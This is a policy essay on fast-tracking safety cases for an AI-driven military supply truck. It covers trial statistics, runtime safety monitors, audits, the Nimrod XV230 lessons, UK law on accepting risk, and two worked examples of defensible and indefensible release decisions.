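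The clearest outcome so far came in the Budget of 28 October 2026. *Defence takes focus in UK Budget’s £400m drone commitment* (Browning, 2026) reports that the government will set up a drone regulation unit, led by the Ministry of Defence, to reduce regulatory barriers and create clearer routes for testing. The government will also legislate for a "regulatory carve-out" for products such as drones. Browning reports that it has not yet explained how the unit will work or which rules the unit could change. Members of the opposition also want easier testing. In April, the MP David Reed proposed a clause that would let an authorised person approve drone flights for routine testing and training, according to the parliamentary debates published on TheyWorkForYou.

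A sandbox could improve the truck's safety case if it allowed trials in places where the truck is now barred. Suppose the law let 20 trucks drive on public roads between bases for a year. They would log 58,400 hours in varied weather and encounter people the supplier had not chosen. Because those people would share the risk, the supplier would still have to show that the truck was safe enough to begin the trials. The sandbox also would not reduce the number of hours needed to support a failure rate.

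### The truck's calendar

The schedule below assumes a safety monitor that misses no more than 1 in 100 of the detector's dangerous failures, and reserves half of the truck's limit of 10⁻⁵ for the brakes and everything else. The detector may then fail dangerously at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. To show this with 97.5 per cent confidence, 20 trucks must drive about 7,400 hours in total without a dangerous detector failure, which takes 46 days. The other durations are invented but meant to be plausible.

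| Task | Weeks after contract | Possible before contract? | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and agreement on evidence | 1–4 | Mostly | Adapt the analysis of a similar truck |
| Collecting and labelling pictures | 3–12 | Partly | More cameras and more people |
| Building and testing the monitor | 3–14 | Yes | Buy a proven one |
| Training and internal tests | 8–14 | Partly | More computers |
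| Independent verification | 15–16 | Only collecting the pictures | More testers |
| Installation and staged challenges | 17–19 | Only preparing the tracks | More tracks |
| Driving trial with the frozen model | 20–26 | No | More trucks |
| Final independent review | 27–29 | No | Reviewers who have followed the work |

These tasks would take 48 weeks if done one after another. Overlapping them cuts the total to 29 weeks, a little under seven months. The monitor's engineers don't need to wait for the detector, and developers can start training while others are still collecting pictures. Reviewers can read the hazard analysis in week 5 and object to a missing posture while it is still easy to photograph.

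The last four tasks have to follow in order, because testers cannot verify a model until it has been built, and hours driven with an earlier version count for little. More trucks would shorten the driving trial, since 40 trucks log the hours in 23 days, but the supplier would still have to wait for winter to test in snow. If it collects its pictures and runs its trial between April and October, it has almost no evidence about snow, and the safety case has to exclude snow until the supplier can test in it.

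Time spent on the contract adds to the total. If the ministry takes three months to sign and the supplier starts only then, the truck is ready after 42 weeks, which is too late for a unit that needs it in nine months (about 39 weeks).

The schedule also assumes that nothing goes wrong. Even a detector that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 31 per cent chance of at least one dangerous failure during the driving trial. If it fails in the last week and the supplier retrains it, retraining and verification take four weeks, installation and new challenges one, the second trial seven and the review three. The truck is then ready 41 weeks after the contract instead of 29.

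The supplier and the accountable person could agree to extend the trial after a single failure instead of restarting it. If the supplier leaves the model unchanged, the trucks need about 3,800 more hours, or 24 days, without another failure. Under this rule, a detector that only just exceeds its limit has about a 4 per cent chance of passing, up from 2.5 per cent. They must agree on the rule before the trial, because a supplier that can extend any disappointing trial will eventually pass.

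Preparation before the contract saves the most time. Suppose the ministry already owns a hazard analysis for uncrewed trucks, a library of labelled military pictures and a proven monitor. The supplier then needs one week to adapt the analysis, and has local pictures and a trained model by week 7. Verification and installation take two more weeks. After the seven-week driving trial and a two-week review, the truck is ready 18 weeks after the contract, or 31 weeks after the ministry started the purchase.

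The ministry is piloting an AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions with varied and hostile inputs. CSIS recommends investing in it so that it becomes permanent and large enough for the purchases that the three-month route will generate. Such an arena could reveal weaknesses in the detector before anyone signs a contract, though it would not replace driving the truck.

With the same preparation, the supplier could finish within three months of the contract by cutting the driving trial to two weeks. Twenty trucks would log 2,240 hours, which supports a rate of only about 1.6 × 10⁻³ dangerous detector failures an hour. With the monitor, the truck would fail up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, about three times its share of the limit. If the base also closed the route to people on foot and this cut encounters to a tenth, the rate would fall to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is low enough. The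 supplier could therefore write a safety case in three months for a truck on a closed route, provided the monitor's miss rate does not rise and the route stays closed.

### The case for fielding early

People who favour speed argue that delay also leads to deaths. If enemy fire kills someone in a crewed truck once every 20,000 driving hours, a fleet that drives 14,400 hours in 90 days would lose 0.72 lives on average. Driverless trucks that just met the limit of 10⁻⁵ failures to stop per driving hour would kill 0.14 people over the same period, even if every failure were fatal. On these figures, every three months of further testing would lead to more than half an additional death on average.

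But nobody knows the driverless truck's failure rate when it is new. If it were 2 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, which a clean 90-day trial without a monitor cannot rule out, the fleet would kill 2.9 people in that time. Early fielding saves lives only if the rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁵. Without a monitor, the fleet would need 60,000 clean hours, or about a year, to support the claim that the rate is that low. With a monitor that misses 1 in 100 dangerous failures, it would need only 600 clean hours, or about four days. The argument for early fielding is therefore much stronger for a truck with a good monitor.

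The sum also counts all deaths equally. Soldiers who drive under fire may welcome the trade-off, but a villager beside the road gains nothing from it.

Another argument for early fielding is that it produces the best evidence. Hegseth's memorandum calls for putting AI in operators' hands, "gathering feedback within days not years" and updating faster than an enemy can adapt. Real use exposes a detector to uniforms, dust and habits that test planners miss. An enemy's tactics may also have changed by the time a two-year trial ends.

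But restrictions that make early fielding safe also slow down learning. The truck on the closed route still needs about 5,100 hours of driving among people to complete its original trial. The fleet would log those hours in 32 days on an ordinary route, but it meets a tenth as many people on the closed one, so the same number of encounters would take 320 days. To finish sooner, the supplier would have to stage encounters with dummies or reopen the route in steps.

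The best-known example of learning in the field comes from Ukraine. In a 2025 CSIS report on Ukraine's use of AI in autonomous warfare, Kateryna Bondar found that autonomous navigation raised the share of attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. She also describes developers who train small models on small data sets so that they can retrain them quickly. These results support the claim that rapid updates make weapons more effective. They provide little evidence about safety, because when an attack drone misses, its owner usually loses only a cheap aircraft, whereas the truck's failures can kill the soldiers it serves.

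Cargo drones are more like the truck. Browning reports that troops in Ukraine have used Windracers' ULTRA, an uncrewed aircraft developed for humanitarian deliveries, for resupply and reconnaissance. Its earlier civil work is a good precedent for gathering evidence before a military purchase. But Browning gives no accident rate, and unlike a truck, an aircraft in flight rarely has to avoid people on foot.

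An older American programme has better records. In 2007, the Pentagon began sending thousands of mine-resistant trucks (MRAPs) to Iraq while tests continued. A Marine Corps report in June 2008 recorded 66 MRAP accidents over seven months, including nearly 40 rollovers. Early use had revealed a serious hazard, and the army could respond with driver training. However, a detector's near misses can go unrecorded much more easily than a rollover. The trucks' benefit was also less certain than it seemed. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that MRAPs had protected troops no better than cheaper vehicles with medium armour.

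### The case for keeping established thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that urgency is weakening standards that took decades to build. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they trace today's risk thresholds for defence systems to the first risk analyses of the Cold War, such as those for nuclear systems. Because these thresholds set how much risk to human life a society will accept, they argue that democratic deliberation should determine them. They say AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over that decision, citing an arms race and speculative dangers to humanity.

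They call one of the methods "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established safety terms and techniques with vaguer ones. For example, a supplier might report that experts tried to make a model misbehave and call the result a safety evaluation. That exercise may be useful, but it gives no failure rate and does not connect the model's errors to a hazard. An official who accepts it in place of a safety case lowers the threshold without deciding what the new one should be.

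Khlaaf and West also think that if a country fields insecure systems to stay ahead in a race with an enemy, it ends up less secure, because the enemy can exploit those systems. They conclude that AI must meet the same assurance requirements as other defence systems.

They mainly criticise foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, which have no fixed purpose and are trained on data that a buyer often cannot inspect. The truck's detector has one task and a stated operating domain, so some of their criticism does not apply to it, but their point about thresholds does. If the ministry openly accepts a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ for six months because drivers are dying on the road, officials can defend that decision and others can challenge it. If the ministry instead keeps 10⁻⁵ in the safety case but accepts a trial that supports only 2 × 10⁻⁴, it has accepted more risk without anyone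 having to argue for it.

Recent American tests show what can go wrong when autonomous systems are introduced quickly. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and another had run into it. In a separate test, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error. Supporters of rapid acquisition can fairly argue that the tests exposed these faults before combat, but that argument holds only if testing still takes place. People working near a prototype also need protection from it.

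Equipment bought for an emergency also tends to stay in use afterwards. The British army bought Mastiff, its version of an MRAP, for Iraq and Afghanistan and kept it after the campaigns ended. A safety case written for one road under fire does not cover peacetime driving among civilians, where the truck no longer saves drivers from attack, which was the reason for accepting extra risk. An early release should therefore have an expiry date, after which the truck stops operating unless the supplier has produced the missing evidence.

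Khlaaf and West's argument does not rule out a restricted truck whose evidence meets the established threshold, and such a truck would provide most of the benefits of early fielding. The remaining dispute is over what to do when the need is real but the evidence falls short. In his memorandum, Hegseth decides in advance in favour of speed. Judging from the truck's figures, the decision should probably depend on how many lives would be lost through delay, how well the monitor works and who will be in the road.

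## Who checks the safety case and who accepts the risk

A supplier under pressure to deliver cannot decide for itself that an incomplete safety case is good enough. In Britain, the accountable person makes that judgement. That person has no time to look through two million images and relies on others to have checked them properly.

### The route to a decision

Suppose the supplier has finished the truck's safety case and the report that summarises it. Under Def Stan 00-056, these people then deal with it:

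| Who | Who appoints them | What they can examine | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The ministry, by contract | Everything it holds | To share material that it has no right to disclose |
| Supplier's safety auditor | The supplier | The work of the supplier and its subcontractors | To report favourably |
| Independent safety auditor | The ministry | The information set behind the case | To report favourably |
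| Safety committee | The ministry, with the supplier taking part | The information set and audit findings | To endorse the work |
| Accountable person | The ministry | The safety case report and the advice of the others | To accept the risk |

The supplier's auditor must be independent of the teams under audit and checks whether they followed the safety management plan. The audit can be favourable even if the plan was poor, provided the teams followed it exactly. The Ministry of Defence expects its own independent auditor to also question the plan.

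However, the standard mentions an independent auditor only "if one is appointed". In its guidance, the Ministry of Defence asks for at least one audit report per project, and either auditor can write it. The truck's case could therefore reach the accountable person without an outside audit.

The supplier must give any independent auditor "reasonable access" to the information set. If foreign export controls or another obstacle prevents this, the supplier must tell the ministry as early as possible, and the parties look for a solution, often a non-disclosure agreement. The audit report should list what the auditor expected but did not receive, with the reasons. The accountable person would do well to read that list before the conclusions. The IET, a British engineering institution, warns that the auditor has authority to enter other companies only if the contract grants it.

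The auditor's independence also has limits. The supplier may comment on drafts of the audit report, and under the guidance the safety committee approves the final version. According to the Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee*, a committee can make decisions when five participants attend: the delivery team's safety lead, the project safety manager, the design organisation, a customer representative and the author of the safety case report. The list does not include the independent auditor, although a project may extend it. For the truck, the ministry should add the auditor and a soldier from the unit that will work beside it.

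Under the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy (JSP 376)* (2024), the senior responsible owner, who runs the whole programme, is generally accountable until the truck enters service, and the user is accountable after that. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) says the user should formally accept ownership and review the safety case at least every two years. A two-year gap would be far too long for a detector that the supplier retrains twice a year.

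### What the commander receives

The commander who sends the truck out may never read the safety case. The unit instead receives the command summary, which the supplier draws from the safety case. The Ministry of Defence wants the summary to cover limits and assumptions, situations the case leaves out, the main risks and ways to reduce them, and emergency plans. The summary should also help a commander who unexpectedly has to operate outside the limits.

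For the truck, a useful entry might read: "At 10 metres per second, the truck needs 30 metres to stop safely. At 15 metres per second, it needs 57.5 metres, but it cannot recognise people more than 40 metres away." A commander under fire can weigh these distances against the need to hurry, whereas a mean average precision of 0.92 would not help with that decision.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The ministry and its contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft about 18 months earlier.

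*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the fire and the safety case. Fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and reached a duct that carried very hot air past a fuel tank. Three changes had created the danger: the original designers fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, engineers extended its use in about 1979, and they made air-to-air refuelling permanent in about 1989. The refuelling equipment was first added urgently for the Falklands War in 1982.

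BAE Systems produced most of the safety case, a project team in the ministry managed the work, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, records that BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", so it had not finished assessing 70 per cent of them.

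None of the later checks corrected this. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems did not disclose the scale of the unfinished work when it presented the results in 2004, and that QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports. The ministry's team then classified the fire risk from the duct as tolerable. BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

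The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a form-filling exercise. The assumption was weak even statistically, because the aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment for much of that time and its early record was poor evidence about the later design. A supplier makes the same mistake by counting every hour driven with earlier versions of a detector as evidence for the retrained one.

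There were also specific warnings. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *“PIPER 25” OIL & GAS UK CONFERENCE*, a 2013 speech by Haddon-Cave, describes fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that people had come to regard as normal. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. The safety case was still unfinished, so the team could have looked again at the duct.

Schedule contributed even though the work took far longer than the truck's supplier would have. It ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, yet the review found rushed work and cut corners. Meanwhile, reorganisation and budget cuts had distracted the ministry. *XV230 Chapter 13*, a chapter of the review on the UKMAMS OBA veterans' website, cites a 1998 airworthiness report that warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands.

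A long schedule therefore does not guarantee a careful safety case, and a short schedule is dangerous mainly when people hide what they did not have time to do. If the truck's supplier delivers in four months and marks ten hazards as open, the accountable person can at least restrict the truck's use to account for those hazards.

In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of the military safety case regime of that time, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from operators, and audits that looked only at process. The review had proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. The ministry kept the old name but created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently. DE&S, the ministry's purchasing body, counts the Authority's creation among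 the most significant results of the review.

### Leveson's criticism

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

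A 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason illustrates the bias. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "numbers that go up by two" and proposed only sets that fitted their guess. The rule was "numbers that go up", and only six students found it without first announcing a wrong rule.

The truck's testers could easily do the same. If they believe the detector finds people, they will probably have people walk across the track, and the truck will stop each time. But it would also stop if the detector had learned to find tall, moving shapes. To tell the two explanations apart, somebody has to test a case that could prove the testers wrong, such as a sentry standing still.

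British requirements partly address this problem by making the supplier do work that could find counter-evidence. The Ministry of Defence also asks for proof in the safety case report that somebody has challenged its conclusions. A supplier determined to avoid scrutiny could meet both requirements with one sympathetic review meeting. Written defeaters are harder to dismiss because each needs an answer, although an author who chooses the defeaters can pick ones that are easy to answer.

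Independent challenge deals with the bias more directly, provided the challenge is real. The Nimrod's independent adviser did not read the reports. The truck's auditor should therefore write a list of doubts before seeing the supplier's answers, and should report to the accountable person both directly and through the committee. The ministry should pay the auditor the same whatever the verdict.

The Nimrod case gives Leveson only limited support. BAE Systems was supposed to identify and assess hazards, which is much the same work she recommends, and it did not finish the job. People who expect to find no hazards can be as careless in a hazard analysis as in a written argument. Her criticism of the incentives is still persuasive, because a supplier paid to deliver a safe truck gains nothing from proving that the truck is dangerous.

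### Whether reviews catch errors

Leveson also complained that supporters had little evidence that safety cases work, and this remains largely true. The NASA report *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017) draws on a survey of more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. Much of the support it gathered was professional experience, not controlled comparison. No study appears to have shown that projects with safety cases have fewer accidents than similar projects without them. Such a study would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and projects differ in many other ways.

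The evidence that errors get into finished arguments is better. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) examined real safety arguments and found enough faulty reasoning to classify it in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Their study shows that authors and reviewers miss errors, but not how many a good review removes. In Rohlinger and colleagues' study, two reviewers often scored the same defeaters differently, which is another reason not to rely on a single reviewer.

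The ministry could test how well its reviewers find faults by using error seeding, a technique from software testing. Suppose it hides 20 deliberate faults in a copy of the truck's safety case, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 30 genuine faults. If genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers catch about 60 per cent, so the case contained about 50 genuine faults and about 20 remain. Planted faults are probably easier to find than a missing kind of picture, so this estimate of the remaining faults is probably too low, but it would still be better than assuming that the review found everything.

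### What reviewers need for a learned component

An auditor can judge a braking calculation from a few pages, but judging the detector requires the pictures, labels, trained model and records of how developers chose that model.

Take the fault in which labellers overlooked soldiers lying down. If such soldiers appear in one picture in 1,000, an auditor who checks 299 pictures at random has a 74 per cent chance of seeing none. To see about 299 of them, enough to show that labellers missed fewer than 1 per cent, the auditor would need to look through 299,000 pictures. At ten seconds each, that takes 830 hours.

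The auditor could use the collection records to find the days when troops practised taking cover, then check the pictures from those days for soldiers nobody labelled. Searching the labels for "lying down" would be quicker, but it would miss these soldiers because they have no label. The auditor needs access to the whole collection and its records, since a sample chosen by the supplier might leave those days out.

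Some checks of the model take much less work and don't require the auditor to understand its weights. For example, a program can calculate a short digital fingerprint from the weights. If the fingerprint of the model on the truck matches that of the model in the test report, the supplier has almost certainly installed the right version.

Suppliers have good and bad reasons to withhold material. The training pictures may show classified equipment, or the supplier may fear that a competitor will copy its methods. If the detector began as a commercial model, the pictures used to train it may belong to a company that has no contract with the ministry. The Ministry of Defence suggests that bidders explain in their tender what they cannot disclose and how they will deal with that. The ministry can then choose another bidder, which is much easier than forcing disclosure from a supplier that has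 already won the contract.

Inspection on the supplier's premises solves some of these problems. The supplier could also let the auditor test the model without copying it. The auditor could then find that the detector misses kneeling soldiers, but could not reliably tell whether developers trained it on the pictures meant for the final check. If the supplier will not provide the evidence, the auditor should treat the claim as unsupported, and the accountable person should rely on the safety monitor or restrict the truck's use.

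Skills are scarce too. Where no formal training in a new technology exists yet, the Ministry of Defence lets suppliers put more weight on transferable skills and seek outside advice. The ministry's own reviewers face the same shortage. Tim Kelly of the University of York warned in *Are "Safety Cases" Working?* (2008) of an imbalance of skills between the people who write safety cases and those who must challenge them. For the truck, a safety auditor and a machine learning specialist would probably do better together than either would alone, because the specialist would recognise an overfitted model and the auditor would ask what happens when the truck brakes on ice.

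### Accepting a shortfall lawfully

British safety law allows imperfect evidence. The ALARP test comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and the Ministry of Defence allows officials who apply it to consider a safety measure's effect on operations as well as its cost and delay. Urgency can therefore affect whether a measure is required, but officials may reject it only if the sacrifice involved is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

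A shortfall in evidence needs slightly different treatment from a known risk. Another month of testing helps the official decide whether to release the truck, restrict it or send it back, but does not in itself make the truck safer. If a bad result would change the decision and waiting would do little harm, the official should wait. If troops are dying in the meantime and strict limits would control the risk, an early release may be the safer choice.

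The risk must also be tolerable to the soldiers who take it and to wider society, whose view the Ministry of Defence includes in that judgement. The ministry's 2024 guidance on risk reserved very high risks for exceptional circumstances. Its examples included actual or imminent combat and saving a life, but not meeting a delivery deadline.

When the Ministry of Defence cannot both meet a statutory standard and deliver the equipment it needs, it may rely on an exemption, but only after officials have considered and rejected every other course. The ministry requires exemptions to last for a defined period and to be reviewed before they expire. An expiry date on an early release of the truck serves the same purpose.

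The leading court case on military equipment is *Smith v Ministry of Defence*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2013. Some claims arose after one British Challenger tank fired on another in Iraq in 2003. These claimants said the ministry had failed to provide suitable identification equipment and training. Other claims concerned soldiers who died in Snatch Land Rovers, lightly armoured vehicles that gave poor protection against roadside bombs.

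The ministry asked the court to dismiss the claims without a trial. It relied partly on combat immunity, the rule that soldiers owe no duty of care in negligence for what they do while fighting. The court let the claims go ahead by four votes to three. The majority held that combat immunity should be narrow and did not automatically cover decisions made before the fighting about equipment and training.

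Lord Hope said that judges hearing right-to-life claims should generally leave alone high-level decisions bound up with politics and the actions of people in direct contact with the enemy. Claims that fall between these two areas could succeed, depending on the facts, but courts must not impose unrealistic or disproportionate duties on the armed forces. The court did not decide whether the ministry had been negligent, so the case sets no standard for how much evidence a piece of equipment needs.

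An official who approves the truck from an office in Britain, with several weeks to consider the evidence, probably falls between Lord Hope's two areas. The truck's use in a war zone would not by itself protect the decision from a court. Holding back a useful truck to tidy its safety case also carries legal risk, since the Snatch claims were partly about delay. In 2017, the defence secretary apologised to bereaved families for the delay in bringing in better-protected vehicles that could have saved lives.

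Crown immunity protects the Ministry of Defence from prosecution under the 1974 Act, although the safety regulator can formally censure it. The ministry reminds contractors that they cannot claim this immunity. A supplier therefore has a strong reason to state the gaps in its evidence openly, even if the buyer is in a hurry.

### Two decisions about the truck

**A defensible release.** A unit in combat is losing one driver in every 20,000 driving hours. The supplier has run a two-week, 2,240-hour trial without a dangerous detector failure, and has shown that the safety monitor misses no more than 1 in 100 such failures, even in dust. These results, plus the allowance for the brakes and everything else, support a total of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures to stop per hour, roughly twice the truck's limit.

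Finishing the trial would take another 32 days. Over that time, crewed trucks would lose 0.26 drivers on average. If the driverless trucks were as bad as the evidence allows and every failure were fatal, they would kill 0.11 people. The independent auditor has checked the labels but objects that nobody has tested the truck in snow or near villages.

The accountable person releases the truck for 45 days on a military road with no civilians, and bans it from driving in snow. Engineers build the speed cap and route boundary into the monitor. The approval lapses unless the supplier completes the missing hours, and any dangerous detector failure triggers an immediate review. A radar would reduce the risk further but take eight months to fit, so the accountable person orders it for the next version without delaying this one. The written decision includes the auditor's objection and the figures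 above.

This decision could still lead to a death, but it would be defensible because the official knew the size of the gap, compared it with the danger of waiting, and limited who was exposed.

**An indefensible release.** The same truck is due to appear in an exercise at a British base in ten days. In its two-week trial, the scanner stopped the truck three times for people the detector had missed. The supplier recorded these as "nuisance stops" and reported a clean trial. It also refused to let the auditor see the training pictures. The accountable person gives the truck an approval with no expiry date because a civilian version has worked in warehouses for years.

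With three dangerous failures in 2,240 hours, the trial can only support a claim that the detector fails dangerously no more than about 3.9 × 10⁻³ times an hour. Even with the monitor, the truck could fail 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, nearly eight times the part of the truck's limit allotted to the detector and monitor. Relying on the warehouse record repeats the Nimrod assumption, because people in warehouses don't wear camouflage or lie down in the road.

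The release also has no operational benefit to set against the risk, because no driver is under fire and crewed trucks can carry the same loads. Waiting would cause some embarrassment at the exercise, but that is nowhere near grossly disproportionate to the risk. The official should refuse the release, have the supplier record the three stops as detector failures, and let the auditor examine the pictures before a new trial begins.
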